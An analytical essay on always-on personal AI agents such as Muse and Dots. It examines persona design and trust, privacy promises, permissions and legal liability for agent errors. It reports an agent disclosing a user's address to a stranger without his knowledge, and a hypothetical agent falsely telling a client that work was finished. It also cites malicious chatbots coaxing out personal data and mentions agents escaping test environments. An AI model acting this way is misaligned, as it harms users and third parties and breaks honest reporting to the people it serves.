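In *The Mind in the Machine*, Waytz, Heafner and Epley (2014) put 100 people in a driving simulator. One group drove an ordinary car, another used a car that controlled its own steering and speed, and a third used the same self-driving car with a name (Iris), a gender and a voice. People trusted Iris more than the unnamed self-driving car, as measured by their answers and their physical reactions. When another driver caused an unavoidable crash, they blamed Iris less than the unnamed self-driving car.

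The size of the effect is uncertain because each group had about 33 people. The experiment also can't isolate the effect of the name, because Iris had a voice too. A voice may have a larger effect than a name because it can reassure people or explain what the car is about to do.

*Believing Anthropomorphism* (2024), by Cohn and colleagues, tested some of these features separately. In an online experiment, 2,165 people received answers from a simulated chatbot, either as text or as text with speech. The chatbot called itself either "I" or "the system". Adding speech made people rate the information as more accurate. Saying "I" raised accuracy ratings in only one of the contexts tested, where it also made the answers seem less risky. If Muse's persona affects its users, its voice mode is a plausible feature to test first.

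Newer research finds that making an AI more humanlike does not always increase trust. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes on Engagement and Trust Globally* (Schimmelpfennig, Díaz, Prabhakaran and Davani, 2025) describes two experiments in which 3,500 people across ten countries had real conversations with an AI. Humanlike design made people see the AI as more human, but did not consistently change behavioral measures of engagement and trust. Some design choices that raised stated trust in Brazil lowered it in Japan. Muse and Dots are both expanding internationally, so a character tested on Americans could have a different effect elsewhere.

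How much people rely on an AI also seems to depend on which human qualities they see in it. In *The Influence of Mental State Attributions on Trust in Large Language Models* (2025), Colombatto, Birch and Fleming had 410 people rate a model's mental capacities and then let them revise decisions using its advice. People who considered the model intelligent followed its advice more, while those who thought it had feelings and experiences followed it somewhat less. Other differences between the participants might explain these correlations, but they give some reason to doubt that seeming to have emotions makes people rely on an agent more.

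Experiments on disclosure measure what people reveal, which is closer to granting access than a trust rating is. In *Privacy Concerns in Chatbot Interactions* (2020), Ischen and colleagues found that people disclosed more to a human-like chatbot than to a machine-like one, apparently because the human-like one raised fewer privacy concerns. But the human-like chatbot had no such advantage over an ordinary website.

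The way an AI talks can strongly affect how much people tell it. In *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, Zhan, Carrillo, Seymour and Such (2025) tested chatbots designed to extract personal information on 502 people. These chatbots obtained significantly more of it than ordinary ones. The most effective approach was social. The chatbot offered sympathy and shared stories, and people did not find it especially risky. It also assured people of confidentiality, so warmth may explain only part of the effect. The result is relevant to Muse's instructions about inside jokes and closer relationships, although Meta did not write those to extract personal information.

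A product that seems human can also make people hold back. In *It's Only a Computer* (Lucas, Gratch, King and Morency, 2014), people answered health questions from an animated interviewer. Those who believed a computer controlled the interviewer were less afraid to disclose things than those who believed a person did. Likewise, someone with an embarrassing medical bill may be more willing to show it to "automation" than to a character that has been "becoming someone" for six months.

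### A robot at a locked door

One experiment did measure access, but to a building rather than an email account. In *Piggybacking Robots* (2017), Booth, Tompkin, Pfister and colleagues placed a robot outside locked, key-card student dormitories at Harvard and had it ask passersby to let it in.

Of the 16 people who were alone when the robot asked to come in, 3 (19%) let it in. The researchers then disguised the robot as a food delivery agent for an invented company, Robot Grub, and 16 of 21 people (76%) let it in. The samples were small, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 25 to 75 percentage points, which is substantial even at the low end.

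The disguise gave the robot an ordinary reason to enter, which probably mattered more than the name on it. The result is therefore less relevant to Jolly, since a fuzzy pink heart implies no particular job, than to labels such as "personal assistant" or "chief of staff". Those labels also suggest a reason for access, because people expect an assistant to need their calendar.

Groups also let the robot in more often than individuals did, even without the disguise (10 of 14 groups). An office employee might similarly approve a dot's request because colleagues have already done so.

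| Outcome | Evidence | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| Liking | The 2024 cuteness study; Khadpe and colleagues | Cuteness increases attachment; grand metaphors can disappoint |
| Stated trust | Langer and colleagues; Inie and colleagues; Waytz and colleagues | Some labels and features raise it, but human-sounding descriptions did not overall |
| Reliance | Colombatto and colleagues | People who see intelligence in a model follow its advice more; seeing feelings does not help |
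| Permissions granted | Booth and colleagues | A believable role greatly increased access to a building |

None of these experiments tested an always-on agent or measured whether people connected a real email account or let software spend their money. Those are much bigger steps than telling a chatbot a few things they would otherwise have kept private. Someone who connects a mailbox may hand over 20,000 messages, many of which they no longer remember.

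Voorhees gives a more direct account, but of only one user. Puck asked for each tool only when a task needed it, which made him comfortable expanding its access. He credits the pacing of the requests and doesn't mention the character as a reason. If that is typical, the timing of requests may matter more than the product's character.

### The case for a friendly character

A character can make a complicated product easier to understand and use. Joseph points out that people would rather talk about a "Roomba" than an "autonomous robotic vacuum". In *POV*, Walker, creative chief at the design agency Buck, links AI mascots to the old human habit of seeing faces in everything. If people are going to imagine a character anyway, a designer may as well give them one that is easy to recognize.

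Muse's success gives this argument some support. In *Muse's mission*, Reece points out that ChatGPT Work already gave mobile users a cloud computer like Muse's, but hardly anyone knew. He partly blames the label "Work", which suits few of the personal tasks people want an agent for, while Muse had a playful brand. In *What Meta Got Right With Muse*, Polat (2026), a product designer, also finds nothing fundamentally new in Muse's components and credits its design, marketing and business model. Muse was free for most uses and Meta could promote it to billions of people, so its popularity is weak evidence of the effect of the name or mascot alone.

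An animated character can even help with oversight. If Puck is visibly busy at midnight, its owner may wonder why and open the activity view, while a line in a log would not prompt them to check. A name also simplifies commands, since "Pause Puck" is easier to remember than a menu for suspending background processes.

A cute face doesn't make people welcome an unwanted interruption. Clippy, the animated paperclip that Microsoft added to Office in the 1990s, was friendly, but many users found it more annoying than helpful.

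The character may also make a product look simpler than it is. Karo thinks that dots make agents easy for beginners but hide the agents' reasoning, which could make it harder to learn how they work. A user who thinks "Puck can read my email" may also forget that OpenAI's computers fetch and process it. A permission screen could keep the character and still make this clear: "Puck, which runs on OpenAI's computers, wants to read every message in this account."

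### How to isolate the effect of a name

To test the name by itself, researchers would recruit people who want a personal agent and give them all the same one, called "Puck" in one group and "Assistant" in the other. The agent would have no face or voice, and its model, wording and sequence of permission requests would be the same for both groups.

The researchers should assign the names, because someone who spends ten minutes choosing a name may feel attached to the agent as a result of that effort, whatever the name is. A third group could choose their own names, to show the effect of choosing.

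The participants would need to use their real accounts, since few people care what happens to a practice mailbox. The main outcome would be what they allow at setup and after a month, counted separately for reading a calendar, sending email and spending money. To cover all four outcomes in the same people, the researchers would also record liking and stated trust, and slip a few harmless but clearly wrong actions into the approval requests to see who notices.

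Detecting a small effect requires a large sample. If 50% of people let "Assistant" read their email and 55% let "Puck" do so, researchers would need about 1,560 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. For a ten-point difference, they would need about 390 per group.

They could also let the agent work unasked for half of each group, to test whether a name matters more when the agent is always on. Detecting a five-point difference in the name's effect between the two versions would take about 12,500 people. That is too many for most universities but only about 0.3% of Muse's users in early October, so Meta could run the study easily.

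A user who is too cautious with a reliable agent misses out on its help, so granting more access is not necessarily worse. The researchers could therefore vary the agents' accuracy. People should grant less access to an agent that keeps making mistakes. If they do so when it is called "Assistant" but not when it is called "Puck", the name "Puck" is making them overlook its mistakes. If the "Puck" group grants more on the first day but both groups have granted the same permissions after a month, the name has only led people to grant access sooner than they would have anyway.

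## Do promises of privacy and control lead people to share more?

In surveys, many people say they would not trust an AI agent with their money. Yet Muse, which is of little use without private information, had about 4 million users within a month of its launch. Meta introduced it as "secure, private", and OpenAI tells dots users, "You're always in control". If such promises lead people to share much more, they could be more exposed even when the protections are real.

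### What the surveys asked

In a survey by the consulting firm Accenture, 74% of respondents said they would trust a personal AI agent more than their best friend to shop for them, but only 9% would let it make purchases entirely by itself, according to Blockport's *74% Trust AI to Shop, 9% Allow Fully Autonomous Purchases*. The headline of Hale's *Report claims most of us now trust a personal AI agent* (2026) suggests that most people now trust an agent more than their best friend, but the claim comes from the same survey and concerns shopping.

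Other surveys' questions differ as much as their answers. In the table, SEON's result comes from Bacudo's *US consumers embrace AI agents but fear money risk* (2026), Ipsos's from Practical Ecommerce and Croud's from ConsumerAffairs (2026). Gartner (2026) published its own result.

| Survey | People asked | What the question was about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accenture | 25,590 in 16 countries | Letting an agent shop and complete purchases autonomously | 9% would |
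| Gartner | 322 in the US | Letting AI make the purchase decision | At most 11% would, in any category |
| Ipsos | 1,500 in the US | Letting an agent choose and buy a product without approval | 27% of Gen Z would, 4% of Gen X and younger Boomers |
| SEON | 2,026 in the US | An agent using their card for a purchase they had requested | 50% were uncomfortable |
| Croud | More than 2,000 in the US | Using an AI instant checkout in at least one category | About 75% would |

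Gartner and Croud seem to disagree partly because Gartner's 11% is for the most popular single category, while Croud counted anyone who said yes to at least one. If 20% of people said yes to each of six categories, with each answer independent of the others, 74% would say yes to at least one. This doesn't fully explain the gap, because half of Croud's respondents were comfortable in at least three categories. Another possible reason is that an instant checkout may leave the choice of product to the shopper.

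The results tend to suit whoever paid for them. SEON and Riskified both sell fraud prevention, and Riskified's survey found that 55% of people were uncomfortable with agents buying things for them (Russell, *Survey*). Croud, an advertising and data agency, found shoppers much more willing. The figures may still be accurate, but a company can choose a question that is likely to produce an answer useful to it.

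### Why people use what they say they distrust

One explanation is that the people who used Muse early on aren't the people who are worried. In a survey by the marketing firm Omnisend, 8% of US respondents were fully comfortable with AI completing a transaction, according to Practical Ecommerce. If that holds for all American adults, it is more than 20 million people, about five times as many as used Muse in early October. All of Muse's early users could have come from this group.

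But some people use AI agents despite worrying about them. In SEON's survey, 68% of respondents used an AI agent at least once a week for a personal task, and 50% were uncomfortable with one using their card. Those figures add up to 118%, so at least 18% of respondents must be in both groups.

Those people may be answering two different questions. A weekly "personal task" could be planning meals, which doesn't require a payment card. In a Gallup survey, only 3% of US adults had "a great deal" of confidence in AI's expertise for managing money, but about one in five adults who had sought financial advice in the past year had consulted AI (Morga, 2026, *Some US adults are using AI for financial guidance*). People can ask AI for a second opinion without trusting it much. Muse and Dots also ask before buying, so their users don't have to accept the autonomous purchases that alarm people in surveys.

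The financial technology company FIS found that most Americans are comfortable with AI watching over their money but not with AI spending it (Randall, 2026, *Most Americans are OK with AI managing their money*). Not letting AI spend is a sensible way to avoid unwanted purchases, but it protects privacy less. To watch over someone's money, an agent has to read their bank statements, which can reveal an illness or a separation. Surveys about spending therefore miss much of what people share with an always-on agent.

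People may also share data because the benefit comes now and any harm comes later. Suppose connecting a mailbox today would save someone $10 worth of time on an errand but carries a 1% chance of a $1,500 loss next year. The expected loss is $15, which is more than the benefit. Someone who gives next year's losses half the weight of today's gains will count it as $7.50 and connect the mailbox. A survey question about risk doesn't include the $10 benefit, so the same person may honestly say they would refuse.

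The gap between people's privacy concerns and their behavior is older than AI agents. *Privacy concerns and information disclosure* (Brandimarte, Acquisti and colleagues) describes a 2001 experiment with online shoppers by Spiekermann, Grossklags and Berendt. Even the most privacy-conscious shoppers revealed a lot about themselves, including details unrelated to the product they were buying.

### Two companies selling reassurance

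Fried argues in Axios that whoever wins the race to sell AI assistants will have to reassure people about handing over their emails, finances and health data. Altman and Zuckerberg are both trying to do this. Le Fil IA's *Les créateurs d'agents IA promettent de protéger la vie privée* (2026), an AI-written summary of an article in The Verge, reports that Altman said at the launch of Dots that OpenAI wanted to set a new privacy standard for advanced AI, and that the company spent the day making thinly veiled criticisms of Muse. Zuckerberg had presented Muse as a safer alternative to OpenClaw, designed for privacy and security from the start.

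Meta also says that each person "stays in control of their Muse". OpenAI made the same promise in 2025 about its on-request ChatGPT agent. Dots come with the same assurance, although they can choose their own tasks, which leaves users with less control.

A promise of privacy covers what other people can do with a user's information, while a promise of control covers which choices the user gets to make. A user could have 50 settings and still be unable to stop the provider from misusing what the agent has already read.

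### Three experiments on control

In *Misplaced Confidences* (2013), Brandimarte, Acquisti and Loewenstein tested whether feeling in control makes people disclose more. They compare the possible effect to people driving more recklessly when they wear seat belts. They also distinguish between releasing information, others accessing it, and others using it. Privacy settings mostly govern the release of information, even though the harm comes from how others use it.

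In the first experiment, 132 students answered questions for a new campus networking site. Some of the 40 questions were intrusive, and students could skip any of them. The researchers told one group that the site would publish everyone's profile, and the other that it would publish half the profiles, chosen at random. The second group had less control over whether their answers appeared, but their answers were also half as likely to appear. They answered 61.5% of the intrusive questions, compared with 80.8% in the first group.

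The gap was widest for intrusive questions, and the two groups wrote about equally long answers to the open-ended questions, which took the most effort. This suggests that the second group didn't share less just because they saw less point in filling in a profile that might never appear. But the experiment doesn't separate a lack of control from uncertainty, which people may dislike in itself.

The second experiment, with 200 students, repeated this result and varied the audience. Some students read that only other students could see the site, and others that faculty could see it too. Adding faculty made students less willing to answer intrusive questions when publication was uncertain, but made much less difference when it was certain, perhaps because having control over publication distracted them from who would be reading. The evidence for this is weaker, since the result only just reached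 statistical significance.

The third experiment is the closest to an app's permission screen. It asked 134 students ten yes-or-no questions about behavior such as stealing and drug use, for publication in a research bulletin. One group read that answering a question gave permission to publish the answer. Other groups got boxes to tick if they agreed to publication:

| What students saw | Increase in answers released for publication, compared with no box |
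|---|---|
| One box for all the answers | 25 percentage points |
| A box beside each question | 36 points |
| One box for the answers, plus boxes for gender, age and country of birth | 24 points |

Every student who got a single box for all the answers ticked it. Everyone who was also asked about gender, age and country of birth agreed to publish all three, although these details make a person much easier to identify. The students without a box could have kept any answer private by skipping the question, so the boxes added little protection.

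Students with more control also reported less concern about privacy, but that accounts for only part of the effect. When the researchers adjusted for this, the increase fell from 36 points to 30. A box may also influence students in other ways, for example by making publication seem official.

I find the basic result fairly convincing because it appeared in three experiments with different designs. But the same team ran all three, and independent replications are hard to find. The participants were students, about 22 years old on average, answering a survey. People might be more careful about connecting a mailbox, although they wouldn't look at each message before sharing it, as the students could with each question.

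Promises of privacy can make people share less. Brandimarte and colleagues cite earlier research in which such assurances made people "clam up", perhaps because they reminded people that there was something to worry about. If that applies to agents, "You're always in control" may encourage more sharing than "secure, private". Nobody seems to have tested either phrase on people deciding what to connect to Muse or a dot.

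### Defaults and "always allow"

People value privacy more when they already have it. In *What is privacy worth?* (2010), Acquisti, John and Loewenstein gave some shoppers a $10 gift card that kept their purchases anonymous, and others a $12 card that linked purchases to their names. They then offered everyone a swap. Just over half of those with the anonymous card kept it, forgoing the extra $2, but only about one in ten of those with the $12 card gave up $2 to become anonymous.

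By that reasoning, a provider that trains on conversations unless users object, as Meta does with Muse, will get more data than one that asks first, even if both offer the same switch. Some products offer no switch. An audit described in Rijo's *Only 14 of 29 AI products let users stop ad data sharing* (2026) also found that only 6 of 30 products let users block human review.

A permission can also become a default. In September, Matt Robb, a technology reviewer in Toronto, let Muse sell a keyboard for him on Facebook Marketplace. Within a day, and without Robb's knowledge, Muse had accepted a stranger's offer, given him Robb's address and told him "Yep, I'm here!" when he arrived outside the house late at night.

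Robb later traced the disclosure to "always allow" permissions he had granted when he first connected Muse to Marketplace, where he had entered a pickup address. Grantham-Philips (2026) reports in *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share* that Robb had still expected Muse to check with him. This was reasonable, since Meta says Muse asks before sensitive actions. Robb considered giving his address to a stranger sensitive, but the software treated it as part of a job he had already approved.

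### One more request

Webster (2026), in *Who Really Wants an AI Personal Assistant?*, describes consumers as handing over control to agents gradually, "one key at a time". In an Accenture survey reported by Chain Store Age, 31% said that one successful low-risk purchase, such as reordering household staples, would make them more comfortable with autonomous agents, provided there were safeguards such as an instant override.

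This can be a sensible way to learn whether an agent is reliable. Voorhees was comfortable with a dot that asked for access to each tool only when a task needed it. But a good record on one task is weak evidence about another. For example, reordering detergent correctly 20 times does little to show that an agent can keep a medical letter private.

In Axios' *What happens to the secrets you share with AI* (2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, warns that the more a system knows about someone, the easier it is to make "escalating requests for private details in a way that feels natural". An always-on agent can also choose when to make these requests. If it has just found a flight confirmation, it can offer to watch for delays in return for access to the user's location. Muse asks for new permissions during everyday use, and dots gained the ability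 to use saved passwords two months after their launch.

Considering requests one at a time also hides how much records reveal in combination. For the employee secretly looking for a new job in the earlier example, connecting her messages would reveal nearly twice as much if the agent already had her calendar and purchases, but the permission screen would look the same either way.

### When sharing more is the right response

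A promise can also be useful information. People keep more valuables in a safe than in a drawer because the safe is more secure, not because they have been tricked. If Meta's planned encryption does stop its staff from reading users' files, users have a good reason to share more, and an agent with more information can help them more.

The first experiment's results allow a rough estimate of how good a protection must be to offset the extra sharing it encourages. Suppose a promise increases sharing as much as control did there, from 61.5% to 80.8% of sensitive items, a 31% increase. If the promise is empty, the expected harm also rises by 31%. If the promised protection makes each item at least 24% less likely to cause harm, the expected harm is no higher than before, and users also get the benefits of sharing more. Good encryption could easily reduce the risk from a curious employee by that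 much, but not the risk from an attacker who tricks the agent.

Competition between Meta and OpenAI over privacy could therefore help users, but only if they can tell which promises are backed by real protection. Any company can write "private" on its website for free. If customers can't check, a company that spends heavily on protection gets no more credit than one that spends nothing. Fried thinks Meta needs a new track record, because words can't undo the distrust left by its past use of data.

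### How to make a promise checkable

People can check a promise only if it is specific, such as "A dot never makes a purchase without approval" or, if OpenAI were willing to promise it, "pausing a dot stops all its actions within five seconds". There is no clear test for a promise like "You're always in control".

Outsiders can check some promises without the provider's help. To test whether Muse forgets information on request, researchers could put invented secrets in test accounts, ask the agent to forget them, and see whether any resurface. If none did in 300 attempts, they could be fairly confident that the failure rate was below 1%. A 1% failure rate among 4 million users would still affect 40,000 people.

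Other promises can be checked only by someone with access to the company's systems. For example, users can't see whether Meta's advertising systems receive their Muse conversations, so an auditor would have to trace the data through Meta's computers. A 2020 order from the US Federal Trade Commission already requires Meta to assess the privacy risks of each new product that uses consumer data, and to document its safeguards (EPIC, 2025). If Meta published a version of the Muse assessment, outside experts could look for gaps.

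*How to catch AI privacy violations in data pipelines and agent workflows* (Kota, 2026) points out that a company can complete its privacy checklist and still have an opt-out that misses a later training job. An auditor therefore has to do more than review settings and policies, by switching off training and checking whether data still reaches the training job. Changes to the model or its permissions can also undo a protection, so the results should state which version was tested, and someone should repeat the tests after major updates.

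Some limits don't depend on the provider keeping its promises. In October, Apple said it would add new controls to the Mac because agents were gaining broad access without users' "full knowledge and understanding". If macOS blocks an app from reading messages, users don't have to trust the company that made the app not to read them.

Permissions could also expire unless the user renews them. This would help people who stop using an agent and forget what they connected. It would also help with approvals that gradually cover more than the user remembers, such as the approval for a dot to sign in to a website. It would not have helped Robb, because the stranger arrived within a day; Robb needed a narrower permission.

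The drawback of permissions that expire is more requests. Someone with eight connected services would have to answer 96 renewal requests a year if permissions lasted a month, or 32 if they lasted three months. People might approve these without reading them, as they do with other requests. A renewal request could at least show how the agent has used its access, such as "Your agent read 2,140 emails in the past three months and used 3 of them. Keep this access?" Someone who sees that may decide the access isn't worth keeping.

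Letting a permission expire doesn't erase what the agent has already learned. Ebrahim Bagheri, a professor at the University of Toronto, told Grantham-Philips that there is "no taking back" data an agent has seen. For example, if a user stops a dot from sharing memory with ChatGPT, the information it already received isn't automatically deleted. An expiry date would protect users much better if it also applied to the notes the agent made while it had access.

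## Who is responsible for what the agent does in a user's name?

Muse gave Matt Robb's address to a stranger under an "always allow" permission. Nobody lost money, but a similar mistake could be expensive, and somebody would have to cover the loss.

Suppose a freelance designer gives her agent a general instruction to book travel under $500 for confirmed client meetings and to keep clients up to date. On Friday night, a client writes that he will see her in Portland on Wednesday. He means Portland, Oregon, but the agent relies on an old email about his warehouse in Portland, Maine, and buys a $420 non-refundable ticket there. It also finds a file called "packaging final" and tells the client that the designs have gone to the printer, although they are still on her laptop. So he gives up his reserved slot with a second printer and later has to pay $3,000 for a rush job.

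Muse and Dots currently ask before buying anything, so the ticket purchase requires an agent with wider permission. *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be 'safe and easy to use'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI expects users to eventually let their agents handle purchases entirely, within limits on spending, categories or time periods. The designer's $500 rule is one such limit.

### Can the airline keep the $420?

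The agent's designer is probably responsible, because US contract law generally treats the agent's purchase as the designer's own. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA, 1999) is a model law that every state except New York has adopted, according to the law firm Proskauer. It defines an electronic agent as a program that can start an action or respond to messages without a person's review, which fits Muse and Dots well. Under the Massachusetts version, the Massachusetts General Court's *Section 14*, two such programs can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did.

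Under the official comments to the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), an electronic agent is a tool, and whoever uses a tool is generally responsible for the results. For example, if a business programs a computer to order goods when stock runs low, the order is attributed to the business just as if an employee had sent it.

The designer also set a condition and left the software to act on it, but her agent had to work out which Portland the client meant, while the stock computer only had to compare two numbers. The commissioners foresaw that programs might learn from experience and write their own instructions, and they left courts free to interpret the definition accordingly. This gives her an argument, but not a very promising one, because the airline dealt with nobody else.

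UETA's provision on errors is of limited help to the designer because it covers only human mistakes. It lets an individual who makes a mistake on a seller's automated website cancel the order if the site gave no chance to catch the mistake and the buyer reports it promptly, returns what they received and hasn't benefited from it. UETA's comments classify a mistake by the software itself as a "system error", which usually leaves the buyer with the ordinary law of mistake. The designer would have slightly more protection if she had typed the wrong city herself, but most airline sites show a confirmation screen, which removes that protection too.

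Under the ordinary law of mistake, a buyer who makes a mistake the seller doesn't share can usually cancel only if the seller had reason to know of it or if enforcing the contract would be grossly unfair. An airline has no reason to suspect that a ticket to Maine is a mistake. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), programs on a cryptocurrency exchange traded at about 250 times the market price, and the exchange reversed the trades. Singapore's highest court held that the exchange had no right to do so, because the programmer on the winning side had not written his software expecting to profit from someone's mistake. That ruling doesn't bind US courts, but the same reasoning would favor the airline.

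A federal rule makes airlines offer a free 24-hour hold or cancellation, but only for flights at least a week away. The rule doesn't cover the designer's flight, which leaves in five days.

### Does a standing permission authorize the payment?

The designer might ask her bank to reverse the charge as unauthorized. For debit cards and bank transfers, Regulation E, under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, protects consumers when another person takes money without actual authority and the consumer gets no benefit. However, its official commentary covers cardholders who give a relative or co-worker their card and permission to use it. If that person spends more than allowed, the cardholder bears the whole loss until they tell the bank to stop accepting that person's transactions.

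The commentary was written with people in mind, and software isn't a "person" under the regulation. A bank could argue that the designer made the payment herself with a tool, or that the provider made it using access she had granted. She would probably lose under either argument.

Credit cards have a different test. Under Regulation Z, which implements the Truth in Lending Act, a cardholder owes at most $50 for unauthorized use. But a use isn't unauthorized if the person using the card had actual, implied or apparent authority, and other law, mostly state law, determines whether they did. A user's rule to book travel under $500 seems to give the agent authority to buy a $420 ticket to Maine, even if she never wanted to go there.

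The outcome depends partly on how the agent came to buy the ticket. Courts have barely begun to consider such purchases, so the entries below are estimates of how likely the arguments are to succeed.

| What led to the purchase | Her case against the bank | Her case against the provider |
|---|---|---|
| She asked for Oregon, and the agent bought Maine | Weak, because she let it use the card | Strongest, because her request proves the error |
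| She approved the Maine ticket on a screen | Very weak | Weak, unless the screen hid the destination |
| The agent acted under her general rule | Weak, but open to argument | Uncertain, because the rule names no city |
| An attacker tricked the agent | Better, though she had given the agent access | Depends on how reasonable the provider's defences were |

The third row is the always-on case. The provider can say that the agent followed the rule, since the meeting was confirmed, the fare was under $500 and the client did have premises in Portland, Maine. The designer can answer that she allowed travel to meetings, and there was no meeting there. The lack of a request also helps her in one respect, because a provider can often blame a bad result on a vague request, but here its software chose the moment, the destination and the fare.

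### Who owes the client $3,000?

The client will probably hold the designer responsible first, because he hired her and the email came from her account. Many US courts follow a rule on negligent misrepresentation from the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of the case law. Under this rule, a business that carelessly gives false information is liable for the financial loss of someone who reasonably relies on it.

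A Canadian tribunal applied similar law to a chatbot in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). The airline's chatbot had wrongly told a grieving passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay the passenger about C$812, including interest and fees.

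Like Air Canada, which chose to put the chatbot on its website, the designer chose to let an agent write to her clients. She might still argue that she took reasonable care, for example because the agent had sent hundreds of accurate updates. That defence would be much weaker if she had already caught it reporting unfinished work as finished. It also wouldn't help if her contract with the client promised accurate progress reports, because someone who breaks a contract is normally liable even if they were careful.

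Since January 2026, California has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This rule could apply to both the designer and the provider. They could still dispute what caused the loss, or argue that the client should have checked with the printer.

### Can the designer pass the cost to the provider?

Her first obstacle is the provider's terms. OpenAI's general terms of use in 2025 offered its services "as is" and capped its liability at the greater of $100 or what the customer had paid in the previous 12 months. Meta's general terms had a similar cap. Under those terms, someone who had paid $20 a month for a year could recover at most $240, and someone using Muse free could recover at most $100. Newer or product-specific terms may set different limits, and courts sometimes refuse to enforce such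 caps.

Product liability law could let a customer sue despite a contract, but it mainly covers injuries and damaged property. In most US states, a customer can't use it to recover a purely financial loss, such as a wasted fare. Courts also haven't settled how far software counts as a product. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims over a teenager's death proceed against the chatbot company Character.AI, but only where they concerned the app's design.

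The client never agreed to the provider's terms, so the cap shouldn't limit his claim. But he would have to show that the provider owed him a duty of care, and courts are usually reluctant to find one when a stranger has lost only money.

### What Link and Wallet cover

Private protections may be quicker than a lawsuit, but they cover some mistakes better than others. Meta says purchases Muse makes through Link get Link's purchase protections at no charge. These include cover for damaged or lost items and price drops, free returns, and a return guarantee on "eligible purchases". The designer's ticket is neither damaged nor lost, so her best hope is the return guarantee. Similar guarantees from credit card companies often exclude tickets, so she would need to check whether Link's does too. None of these protections would repay the client.

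OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) promises a security check for every purchase, meant to prevent wrong ones. The user reviews the items, the total and the card, then approves with something like Face ID or a fingerprint. As with Link, neither the agent nor the business sees the real card number.

Constantin adds that each approval creates a record of what the user allowed the agent to buy. That record supports the user's complaint if the agent buys something else, but it helps the airline if she approved "Portland (PWM)" without noticing that PWM is the code for the airport in Maine. Users keep their card's protections for eligible disputes, such as a defective item, but here the airline has supplied the seat that the agent ordered. Businesses also keep control of returns, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa* (2026), so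 Wallet doesn't make a non-refundable fare refundable.

When OpenAI allows purchases under a spending limit, the record may show only that the designer allowed travel under $500, not that she wanted this ticket. Some businesses have avoided such disputes by refusing agents altogether. United Airlines said in November that it would block agents from booking tickets.

### How European law differs

European law makes it harder for an agent to buy something the user hasn't approved. The EU's second Payment Services Directive lets a payer consent to a series of payments in advance, but for most online card payments it also requires authentication tied to a specific amount and recipient. Exceptions include small payments and some that the merchant starts. A $500 travel rule alone would often not meet the authentication requirement, so the user would still be asked to approve each ticket. The bank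 must normally refund an unauthorized payment at once, and the customer usually bears at most €50 of the loss.

Once the designer has authenticated the payment, she has little protection if the booking is for the wrong city. The EU's 14-day right to cancel online purchases doesn't cover passenger transport. Sellers must give consumers a way to correct input errors before ordering, but this won't help much if her agent clicks past the correction screen.

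The UN trade law commission's *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024) offers a fairer rule, though it takes effect only where a country adopts it. It generally attributes an automated system's actions to the person using it. But the other party can't rely on an action if they knew or should have known that the user could not reasonably have expected it. An airline might therefore be unable to hold the designer to 40 tickets that her agent bought for the same seat row in one minute, but it could still hold her to a single ticket to Maine.

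The EU's new Product Liability Directive expressly covers software and doesn't require proof that the maker was careless. It applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. Dots and Muse both reached Europe days earlier, though a later update that substantially changes an agent could bring it under the new rules. The directive doesn't cover purely financial losses, so neither the $420 nor the $3,000 would qualify. European consumers may do better under contract law, because EU law restricts unfair terms and gives people rights over faulty digital services even when they provide personal data instead of paying money. The designer might not have those rights as a business customer. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

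### What US regulators have done

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over dangers to consumers, according to the Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026). It had issued subpoenas to both companies by mid-October, Washenko (2026) reported in *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. The inquiry reportedly focuses on safety controls, the handling of consumer data, and agents that escaped test environments and probed other companies' systems. These problems are quite different from an agent buying a user the wrong ticket. Neither the FTC nor a state appears to have brought a public case over purchases made or emails sent by Muse or Dots.

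FTC chair Andrew Ferguson has said that existing law applies to companies' agents. Zweifel-Keegan, in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, quotes his reasoning that "if someone tells a tool to do something, and the tool does it", nobody asks what to do about the tool. Ferguson also objects to companies describing agents in human terms to avoid blame.

UETA's comments also compare an agent to a tool. In contract law, the designer is responsible because they used the tool to buy a ticket, but the FTC may hold the company that built and sold it responsible. An always-on agent makes responsibility harder to assign because nobody told it to buy a ticket to Maine. The designer wrote the rule, and the provider's software started the agent, read the mail and determined that the rule applied.

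### What Congress might change

None of the following bills is law, and any that Congress hasn't passed by the end of its current term on January 3, 2027, will lapse. The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, not a formal bill. It would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Three House members published its outline in November, and one of them calls it "a floor – not a ceiling" for state laws (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

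That could help the client, a third party who lost money because of a message nobody intended. Whether a mistaken email counts as an action "against" him would depend on the final wording. The designer is the agent's user, so the provision might not cover her ticket. Most of the draft's measures would also take effect only after 18 months.

Another proposal, the U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act*, might help her more. It has separate sections on the liability of developers and deployers (businesses that use AI) for harm to a business or consumer. It also has a title on unconscionable limits to liability, which could weaken the providers' caps. According to the text on congress.wiki, someone alleging a defective design would normally have to prove that a reasonable alternative could have reduced a foreseeable risk. She could propose an obvious alternative, that the agent ask before buying anything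 non-refundable.

A third proposal, the RISE Act of 2025, would protect some developers from lawsuits if they disclose enough about their models. VentureBeat notes that professionals would remain liable to their clients, as when a lawyer files an AI-written brief without checking it.

### Should the provider or the user pay?

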